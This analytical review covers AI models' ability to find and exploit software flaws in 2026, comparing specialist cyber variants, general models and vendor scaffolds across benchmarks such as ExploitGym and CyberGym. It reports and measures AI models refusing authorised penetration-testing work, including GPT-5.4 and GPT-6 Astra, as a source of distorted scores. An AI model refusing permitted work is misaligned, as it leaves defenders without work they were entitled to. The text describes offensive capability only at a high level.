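The guided agents follow written procedures. For example, the agent that looks for missing access controls keeps two users logged in and checks whether one can read the other's data. With such procedures, Claude found more than twice as many flaws as it did with the same tools and a general instruction. This is strong evidence that the scaffold matters. In 2026, the security companies AISLE and Semgrep also examined whether it does. These runs don't provide evidence for specialized models, because they used Claude.

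With the same scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws and Claude found 83. Gemini also reported 45 flaws that did not exist. Dahiya and colleagues write that in longer runs it lost track of the task and began to test pages at random. On the two smallest applications, however, Gemini found 18 of 20 flaws and Claude found 14. The paper gives no figure for Claude's false alarms in these runs, so the two models cannot be compared on that measure.

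The paper gives no separate results for Attack-LLM, the specialist model made for this kind of work. Dahiya's team writes that SuperIntel's models found about as many flaws as Claude when they replaced it in the fixed sequence of steps. The system description names Attack-LLM as the main model in the reported runs, which contradicts the table. If the counts were similar, specialization brought no measurable gain in finding flaws. Attack-LLM's advantage was that it did not refuse, while GPT-5.4 refused legitimate tests in two or three of every five runs and could not finish the guided procedures.

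Even a similar count overstates the specialist's ability, because the team used the five applications both to generate training data and to test. Attack-LLM may have trained on the same flaws it later had to find. The same team produced the procedures for the guided agents and may have refined them on these applications too, in which case Claude's 70% would be lower on an unfamiliar website.

The abstract's percentages also differ from the table's. The abstract reports that Claude found 4–8% of the flaws without outside tools and 10–19% with them, but the table shows 14% and 31%. The upper ends of the abstract's ranges match the results for the first two applications alone (4 and 10 of 53 flaws), so the abstract may describe an earlier, smaller version of the test.

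### Cisco's exploit drafts

In June 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco tested models on writing exploits for known flaws rather than finding flaws. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, they gave 17 models the public record of each flaw and asked for a short program that demonstrates it. Of the 68 flaws, 46 let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (remote code execution) and 22 let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder (path traversal). The models had to draft each program without running it or seeing the target.

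GPT-5.2 then graded each draft by comparing it with an exploit written by a human expert. It awarded up to 26 points on eight criteria, including whether the draft attacks the right flaw, gives the same result each time, avoids needless damage, and has well-documented code.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on more than 4,500 known flaws, using example exploits that Kimi K2.5, a general model, had cleaned up and explained. On remote code execution, the fine-tuned model's average rose from 6.58 to 9.38 points, the 42.5% improvement reported in the abstract. The best general model, o3, scored 16.96. Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family without the security training, also beat the specialist, with 10.44.

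Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on path traversal from 13.53 points to 10.18. Chen and colleagues suggest that memory helps with these simpler flaws, while remote code execution requires reasoning about several steps. The average over all 68 flaws, weighted by the number in each group, rose from 8.8 points to 9.6, or about 9%.

Most of the gain on remote code execution had little to do with attacking the flaw correctly. The two largest increases were 0.87 points for avoiding damage and 0.72 for reproducibility. The score for attacking the right flaw in the right way, worth up to 5 points, rose from 0.77 to 1.03. The fine-tuned model had learned to write tidier and safer programs, which is useful, but the grades suggest that these programs seldom attacked the flaw correctly.

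Grades from a model that only reads the code don't show whether these programs work. An exploit can follow the right plan but fail because of one wrong address or parameter, which a reader may miss. One grading criterion is whether the exploit succeeds on the first attempt, which the judge can't tell without running it. The judge may also mark down a different method that would have worked, as in the CIPHER test. ExploitGym and ExploitBench avoid both problems by running what the model submits.

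GPT-5.2 was the judge as well as a competitor, so it graded its own drafts. It came second on remote code execution with 16.12 points. It may deserve that place, but a model may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own. The paper reports no check of GPT-5.2's grades against those of human experts, like the one Levi's team made for CyberPal.

Refusals probably distorted the ranking too. GPT-5 came last in both groups. It scored 4.10 points on remote code execution, and more than half of those were for proving that the exploit succeeded, the only grading heading under which a draft without an exploit can earn points. GPT-5 had refused more than 82% of such requests in an early trial, so its low score is probably due to refusals and is weak evidence of how well it can write exploits.

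The choice of flaws may have helped the large models. All the test flaws have published exploits, and some are famous, such as the 2021 flaw in the logging program Log4j. Chen's team kept these flaws out of the fine-tuning data but could not remove them from the general training data of o3 or GPT-5.2. For future tests, the team proposes running each exploit in an isolated environment to check whether it works, and using a model as judge only for qualities such as completeness and realism.

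## Spring and summer 2026: Claude Mythos, cheaper models and the software around them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it decided not to release to the public because of the model's hacking skill. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

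Anthropic credited the results to general ability. Within days, security firms replied that much cheaper general models could find many of the same flaws if good software surrounded them. These first replies did not test a model fine-tuned for security. But if either side is right, buyers have less reason to want a specialized model, because they can get the same results from a stronger general model or from a cheap one with better software.

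### Where the skill came from

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skill to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". The company's red team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, said, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and described them as a result of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, quotes this explanation and finds support for it in tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing. In those tests, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin at finding flaws in websites by reading only their code.

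That evidence fits the claim but doesn't prove it, since a model trained specifically for security audits would also read code well. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) takes the opposite view, suggesting that explicit reinforcement learning, more than a research breakthrough or a larger first stage of training, produced the jump in hacking skill. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic has not published what the model practised on. The word "explicitly" in the claim also allows for some security training. Finding and fixing bugs is an ordinary part of programming, so a model trained heavily on programming will have practised some security work even if nobody labelled it that way.

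Mythos Preview, the strongest hacking model of spring 2026, was a by-product of general training if Anthropic's account is right, or partly a specialist model built on a frontier base if the sceptical account is right.

### How large the jump was

AISI tested the model soon after the announcement and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved expert-level CTF tasks 73% of the time, while no model had solved any before April 2025. It was the first to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Its scores were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit.

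Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment. That result may understate the released model's ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger April version that partners received, and notes that some testers had only the early one. AISI later reported that the April version completed "Cooling Tower", which no other model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

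The gap was widest in writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic employees, reports on three benchmarks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting runs with and without coaching. No other model did so in the same scaffold, though one did on 2 flaws in its developer's scaffold.

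On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Both had two hours per task, and the testers switched off the targets' standard defences. These counts include only exploits of the intended flaw. With other routes included, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and Opus 4.6 36. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution in that setting, so many of the remaining tasks may be impossible.

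Anthropic ran its own models in these tests, but ExploitBench grades automatically, and Lee and Brumley verified Anthropic's results and transcripts.

### AISLE's isolated functions

The most widely cited reply came from Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave small general models the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He argues that a company's advantage in this field lies in the system around the model, including its targeting, its checks and its relations with software maintainers.

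The first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, was 17 years old. A function copied data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. Fort gave eight models just that function, explained where its input came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

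The second flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Spotting it requires working out how a comparison of very large numbers can go wrong. Gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 reconstructed part of it. The other six models did neither, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the code robust. Fort's question had told the models to consider that kind of number error, so even gpt-oss-120b had a strong hint.

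A reader then pointed out that gpt-oss-20b reported the same FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. Fort repeated the test and published the results. The small models did much worse, correctly calling the repaired function safe in 6 of 19 runs, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. A model that reports a flaw whether or not one exists hasn't recognised it, so the eight-out-of-eight result on the vulnerable version is much weaker than it looks.

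Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible outlines, but none came up with the method that Mythos Preview had used to get around a tight limit on space. Some suggested other methods, which Fort did not test. He acknowledges these limits. His tests used single questions without tools, and he describes the results as an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

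### What happens when the model has to search

Choosing the function for the model removes most of the work, because FreeBSD's core contains millions of lines of code, almost all of it harmless, and the researcher has already picked out the 60 lines to read. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection and points out that people cited AISLE's results as evidence for far more than AISLE had claimed. Anthropic's team, by contrast, had in effect asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in a program and let it explore.

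Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, ran a test that fell between the two. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company chose the files that contained Anthropic's published flaws, but not the functions within them. The model under test first divided the file into sections. A separate agent then examined each section and could look up other files to check suspected flaws. The FreeBSD file had 42 sections. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

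| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, network code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan, certificate checks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, number comparison | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, video decoding | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL, certificate checks | partial | partial |

The OpenBSD row suggests that the model matters even when the software is identical, though three attempts per model is weak evidence. If the two models were equally able and had three successes between them, all three would come from the same model one time in ten. Vidoc did not try to build exploits. It also gives no count of false alarms from the other sections, so its results don't show how many a user would have had to sift through.

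*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, with very different results. Semgrep asked several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find vulnerabilities in the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD files. None found either flaw, and most still failed when told which function to examine. Vidoc divided the files into sections, so every passage got an agent's full attention, which may explain part of the difference. It does not explain why models that were told the function failed in one test and succeeded in the other. Whether Opus 4.6 can find these flaws will remain uncertain until someone runs both procedures side by side.

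AISLE answered the objection with nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple program that passes every file in a project through three stages. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how a cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, uses the briefing to look for flaws, and then reviews each finding over several rounds, searching the rest of the project for evidence against it. By default, all three stages use GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family.

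Fort pointed the tool at the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. After ten hours it had produced hundreds of findings that passed its own review. He took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence and examined them with coding assistants. Several were real and previously unreported. The FreeBSD maintainer for the affected code confirmed at least one, and the security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old. All the experiments, including this work and a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total.

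The tool's answer on the original flaw is less complete. Fort tested the tool on the single 1,653-line file that contained the flaw and on the repaired version of that file. The table compares three models' results with those from the earlier test with the isolated function. Each cell shows how many of three runs were correct.

| Model | Function, flawed | Function, repaired | Whole file, flawed | Whole file, repaired |
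|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The review stage eliminated gpt-oss-20b's false alarms but made it miss one flaw, which is good evidence that software can make up for a weak model. Qwen3 32B lost two of its three detections with no benefit in return. Fort argues that a scan of the whole kernel would also have found the flaw, because the tool treats every file separately. That follows for the scan, but he read only the top 30 to 40 of several hundred findings and doesn't show that this one would have ranked among them.

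The tool also has clear limits on harder flaws. Fort ran it on 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably found only a handful. He does not claim it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. With GPT-5.4 nano, the tool costs about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos Preview. The cost per real flaw, including the time people spend checking the findings, would be a better measure, but neither company has published comparable figures.

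### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's June 2026 review largely reconciles the two sides by separating discovery from exploitation. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and fitted a trend to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI calls the advance in exploitation clear. Much of that advance came from the results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

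No similar measure existed for discovery, because every public test either was too easy for the best models or measured something else. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had disclosed, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, and companies that search much harder find more flaws with any model.

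Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, offers a cleaner comparison because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four that were not real. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. By contrast, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April. Both reports can be accurate, since curl is a small program that many people have already searched for flaws and a browser is enormous.

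Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious each flaw is. AISLE's figures fit this conclusion, since small models were strong at flagging the flawed function but weak at recognizing that the repaired version was safe. The ability to build exploits also helps with discovery, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

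AISLE and Vidoc therefore made a good case that finding flaws no longer required the most expensive model, if software narrows the search and checks the results. Neither tested exploitation, where Mythos Preview had its largest lead. Fort acknowledges that exploitation may depend more on frontier models but considers it less important for defenders, who mostly need to find and repair flaws.

Security vendors using the new models got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). XBOW found that Mythos Preview was extremely strong at auditing source code but less strong at confirming exploits, and that it sometimes overstated how much a finding mattered in practice.

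### How much the software adds

Two other companies published figures on the claim that the scaffold matters more than the model. Semgrep tests how well models find places where a web application doesn't check whether a user may see a particular record, so that one customer can read another's data. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, had an F1 of 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Code had 32% with the same prompt. Semgrep's own product, which runs a model inside software built for this task, scored 53–61%. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found.

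The 7-point gap between the two general models is smaller than the 14 to 22 points between GLM-5.2 and Semgrep's product, and the ranking of the general models did not last. In July, Semgrep audited its own benchmark in *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), asking whether GLM's score reflected real reasoning or a lucky shortcut. After GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 appeared in August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* put Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in the lead. GLM-5.3 only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which GLM-5.2 had supposedly beaten, and its results varied enough between runs that Semgrep kept investigating. GLM-5.2's original lead may have been partly chance.

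TrendAI, a security vendor, made a stronger claim in August. Its *Ranked First on CyberGym* reports that its AESIR system solved 97% of the 1,507 tasks, against 84.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. AESIR's main model was the older Claude Opus 4.6, with six others from four developers in supporting roles. About 30% of its solutions used no language model. They came from fuzzing, a technique from the 1980s in which a program tries huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one causes a crash. With good starting inputs from related flaws, fuzzing could solve in a minute what would have taken an AI agent 18 minutes and cost $6.

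TrendAI's results don't support its claim that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 alone at 74% on CyberGym, so AESIR added about 23 points, some of which came from the other, newer models it used. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 without TrendAI's software added about 10 points.

The 97% also reflects long practice on the test. TrendAI developed AESIR over 60 rounds, spending about $6,000 on models, and the system stores what worked on each task for use on similar ones. Its memory covers more than 180 software projects, and CyberGym contains 188. A new model that attempts each task once has no such help. To measure how well AESIR handles unfamiliar flaws, TrendAI would have to freeze its memory and test it on projects it had never seen.

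CyberGym scores may be near their ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so a system working from the descriptions alone would score at most 95%. AESIR scored 97%, so some of its solutions may have come from persistence. Epoch AI says the test no longer separates the strongest models.

Software also helped weaker models in smaller experiments, though it never entirely closed the gap with frontier models. For *Beyond Fable*, the German security firm SRLabs ran a small Qwen model on a laptop and got about as many findings on two applications as it did from Claude Opus 4.6. The findings may include false ones, and SRLabs concludes that a local model can almost match the frontier "but only with the right scaffolding". Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* also found that a good scaffold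 closed most of the difference between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus.

Iozzo's comparison of two GLM models is more directly relevant to specialized models. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model but differ in later training. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, while GLM-5 did not stand out. Later training can evidently change how well an open-weight model finds bugs. It is unclear whether security exercises in particular caused the improvement, because later training usually covers many kinds of work.

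AISLE, Vidoc, Semgrep and TrendAI, the four firms that argued for the scaffold, all sell one. Each would gain if customers decided that the model was a replaceable part, just as Anthropic gains if customers decide that it isn't. This doesn't make their results wrong, and Fort published figures that weakened his argument. But a firm's interests can influence which tests it runs and when it stops improving its system.

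AISLE, Vidoc and TrendAI worked with general models. Only Semgrep, in its later run, tested a model with special security training, GLM-5.3. AISLE's later sales material, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, blurs the difference between a specialized system and a security-trained model. It argues for specialized systems, but its evidence includes both IBM's CyberPal, a fine-tuned specialist that led on written questions, and GLM-5.2, a general model. The clearest support for software over training comes from cases where the model stayed the same. For example, the SuperIntel guided agents more than doubled the number of flaws that Claude found in web applications. ExploitBench is a counterexample, because every model had the same scaffold, yet attacks succeeded on 21 flaws or on none depending on the model.

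### The lag of open-weight models

Anthropic does not release Mythos Preview's parameters, so academic teams and small companies can't fine-tune it and have to start from an open-weight model. The gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier therefore matters to them. In July 2026 AISI estimated that gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

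The estimate comes from matching each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. On AISI's 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. Those two models had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The seven-month figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks.

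The open-weight models were much cheaper. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half the price with either Opus model. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' list prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

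AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may slightly underestimate them. It also cautions that the result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out after the closed models in the comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for general ability, judging GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

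Any specialist built on such a model starts with this lag. Suppose the base model is L months behind the frontier when it comes out, the developer needs D months to train and release the specialist, and the security training is worth G months of frontier progress. The specialist is then L + D − G months behind the frontier at release. If L is between 4 and 7 and D is 3, the training has to be worth 7 to 10 months of progress for the specialist to catch up.

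In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, 7 to 10 months of progress means handling tasks about 2.8 to 4.4 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so the requirement in the summer of 2026 was probably greater.

Published experiments don't show gains of that size on strong base models. The Qwen3 models in the Cyber-Zero study improved greatly on competition puzzles, but they started far behind. OpenAI's training improved gpt-oss-120b by no more than a few points. Without an unusually large gain from training, a specialist built on an open-weight model will tend to trail the frontier general models when it is released, as each of the main Alias models did by one or two tasks.

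GLM-5.3 is the most interesting test of whether stronger open models can do better. Its developer, Z.ai, trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two.

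Those results are close to the frontier, but Z.ai chose the comparison models, and TrendAI's copy of the CyberGym ranking gives GPT-5.6 Sol the same 84.5%. On Semgrep's access-control test, GLM-5.3 was still about a generation behind. Z.ai's security exercises may have contributed much of GLM-5.3's progress or very little. To show which, Z.ai would have to publish scores for a version with the same general training but no security exercises.

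The limit applies only to developers who depend on open-weight models. A frontier lab can specialize its own best general model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and start with no lag.

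## 2026: the laboratories' cyber variants against their own general models

When a laboratory builds a cyber variant from its own best general model, several faults of the earlier comparisons disappear. The base model is known, the comparator is as recent as the specialist, and one team can run both in the same scaffold. The two models still differ in security training and in how often they refuse, and the main difficulty is separating the effects of these two differences. Most of the published scores come from OpenAI. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counts four cyber models from the company in 2026, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April.

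### GPT-5.5-Cyber: permission first, skill later

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders could use the same model with looser safeguards for work such as code review and malware analysis. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised penetration testing and similar work, where vetted defenders still ran into refusals from GPT-5.5.

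OpenAI illustrated the levels with a flaw that was already public. When a user asked for a program that demonstrated the flaw, standard GPT-5.5 refused and suggested defensive alternatives, while the version for vetted defenders wrote the program. When the user asked to try it on a live server, the version for vetted defenders also refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

OpenAI trained the preview mainly to refuse less, so it did not expect the preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every test and still recommended GPT-5.5 to most defenders.

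OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had also trained for skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives its scores on three tests. CyberGym and ExploitGym start from known flaws, while SEC-bench Pro measures how well a model finds flaws over a long search.

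| Test | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 85.6% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym | 39.5% | 25.95% | no score |
| SEC-bench Pro | 69.8% | 63.1% | no score |

Reports disagree about which model the middle column describes. CyberMaterial, a security news outlet, gives the same lower figures for CyberGym and ExploitGym but attributes them to the May preview. The Decoder is more likely to be right, because its table has a separate row for GPT-5.5, in a list where every model except GPT-5.5-Cyber is a general one. If the lower figures are GPT-5.5's, the gap reflects both better skill and fewer refusals, but if they are the preview's, it would come mostly from skill, because the preview already refused less.

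Only ExploitGym shows a large gap. The two scores correspond to about 355 and 233 exploits on its 898 tasks, a difference far too large to be chance. It is also the test where a general model is most likely to refuse, since every task calls for a working exploit. The CyberGym gap is about 57 of 1,507 tasks, which is small but nearly three times its standard error. The lead over Mythos 5 in The Decoder's headline is about 27 tasks, which could be due to chance.

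### GPT-5.6-Cyber: two wins and two losses

With GPT-5.6-Cyber, released on 10 August, OpenAI measured refusals directly. It collected requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits, and counted how many each model answered. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, answered 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the access tier in which vetted defenders use general models. (The cyber variants belong to a stricter tier, Daybreak Red.)

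A request can fail because a screening system around the model blocks it, or because the model itself declines, as OpenAI trained it to. Daybreak Blue removes the screening, yet Sol's answer rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so nearly all of its refusals on this set came from its own training. A tester who switches off only the screening may therefore leave most of the distortion from refusals in place. The answer rate also measures only willingness to answer, not whether the exploits would have worked.

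OpenAI also compared the two models on four tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws, while Sol did better on ExploitBench and, as the first section described, on writing up flaws.

In the internal test of new flaws, the model receives the current release of an open-source project and must produce a technical write-up and a demonstration with the greatest possible impact. Graders score how severe the findings are and how accurately the model judged their severity. OpenAI attributes the variant's lead to its specialized training, but the comparator was Sol under Daybreak Blue, which declined 98% of the advanced requests. It may also have refused some of the work in this test, because the task calls for maximum impact.

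ExploitBench produced the opposite result. In OpenAI's own version of the test, Sol did best within the standard 300 turns and used fewer tokens per solved task. The gap narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit to 600 turns. OpenAI ran every model at its highest public reasoning setting and notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer and use more tokens. The variant therefore needs a larger budget, and a tight cap favours the general model.

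OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for". OpenAI gave it the same cybersecurity risk rating as the general model, High, which is one level below Critical.

ExploitGym scores from June and August cannot be compared directly, because by August OpenAI had moved the test to a new internal version with isolated, hardened environments, which probably made the tasks harder to complete. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, and Help Net Security gives 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym.

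### A stronger general model, then GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, before the company had a new cyber variant to go with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the first model to reach the Critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Because memory of published flaws may have helped Astra get its perfect ExploitBench score, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on running code of its choosing, compared with 11.5% for Sol. The perfect score therefore overstates Astra's skill, but its lead over Sol remained large. During the test, Astra also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an exploit.

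SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, limits the role of memory in another way. Its makers wrote the programs from scratch and never published the source code. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. These gains of more than 30 points came from general progress between the two models, without a separate cyber variant.

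GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, started from Astra. The table shows the three published comparisons between them.

| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Web penetration testing (recall) | 40.3% | 32% |
| RemoteExploitBench | 95% | refused every task |

The variant leads by 6.1 points on ExploitGym. If OpenAI ran all 898 tasks once, that lead is about 2.6 times the standard error, so it is probably real. It is smaller than Astra's 10.3-point lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also advertised a 51% relative improvement for GPT-6 Cyber, but that is over GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it includes the step from Sol to Astra.

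Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the models had no access to the source code in the web test. Because there is no count of false alarms, the eight-point gap could reflect either better judgement or a lower threshold for reporting.

RemoteExploitBench uses business software such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. ETV Bharat reports that Astra refused every task, even under Daybreak Blue, and that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one, where it could not get an exploit to work remotely. One failure and a 95% score imply about 20 tasks, so GPT-6 Cyber's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

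Astra's result on this test doesn't measure its skill. In Irregular's tests, Astra had found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run code on the server, so it could probably have solved some RemoteExploitBench tasks. But for a penetration tester choosing between the two models, Astra's refusals are as bad as failures.

### How much of the lead refusals could explain

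If a general model is as skilled as its cyber variant, the variant never refuses, and the refused tasks are no harder or easier than the rest, then the general model's score divided by the variant's is the share of tasks the general model attempted. On ExploitGym in June, GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 and the variant scored 39.5, a ratio of 0.66, so GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse about a third of the tasks for refusals to explain the whole gap.

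| Test | Variant | General model | Refusal rate that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, June | 85.6% | 81.8% | 4% |
| SEC-bench Pro, June | 69.8% | 63.1% | 10% |
| ExploitGym, June | 39.5% | 25.95% | 34% |
| ExploitGym, November | 48.5% | 42.4% | 13% |
| Web testing, November | 40.3% | 32% | 21% |

None of these rates is implausible. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of its Cybench runs with ordinary access. Reports of the June results omit refusal counts and the access tier OpenAI used to test GPT-5.5, so the gaps on CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro in particular are weak evidence of added skill.

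The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's November claim that the variant wins on most tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". This suggests that refusals do not account for the whole lead, but the coverage does not give the size of the lead on the tasks that both models attempted.

Comparing models only on those tasks also introduces a bias. In an imaginary set of 100 tasks, 60 look harmless and 40 look dangerous. The general model would solve half of each kind if it tried. The variant also solves half of the harmless-looking tasks, but it solves three quarters of the dangerous-looking ones because its extra training covered them. Its true lead is 10 points, with 60 tasks solved to the general model's 50.

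Now suppose the general model refuses 20 of the dangerous-looking tasks and solves 40 of the rest. The raw scores then give the variant a lead of 20 points, double its real advantage of 10. On the 80 tasks that both attempt, the variant solves 45 and the general model 40, a lead of about 6 points. This comparison understates the real advantage by more than a third because it drops the tasks on which the security training helped most. The real advantage lies between the two figures in this example, so a careful report would publish both, along with the number of refusals.

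Refusals also lower success rates more in long tasks. If a general model has a 1% chance of refusing at each step, it has a 72% chance of getting through a 32-step intrusion without refusing, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. An equally skilled variant that never refuses would beat it by a wider margin as tasks grew longer.

According to OpenAI, AISI tested OpenAI's models with the screening switched off to measure their underlying capability. The August answer rates suggest that a model's own training can cause most refusals, so testers also need to count the refusals that remain.

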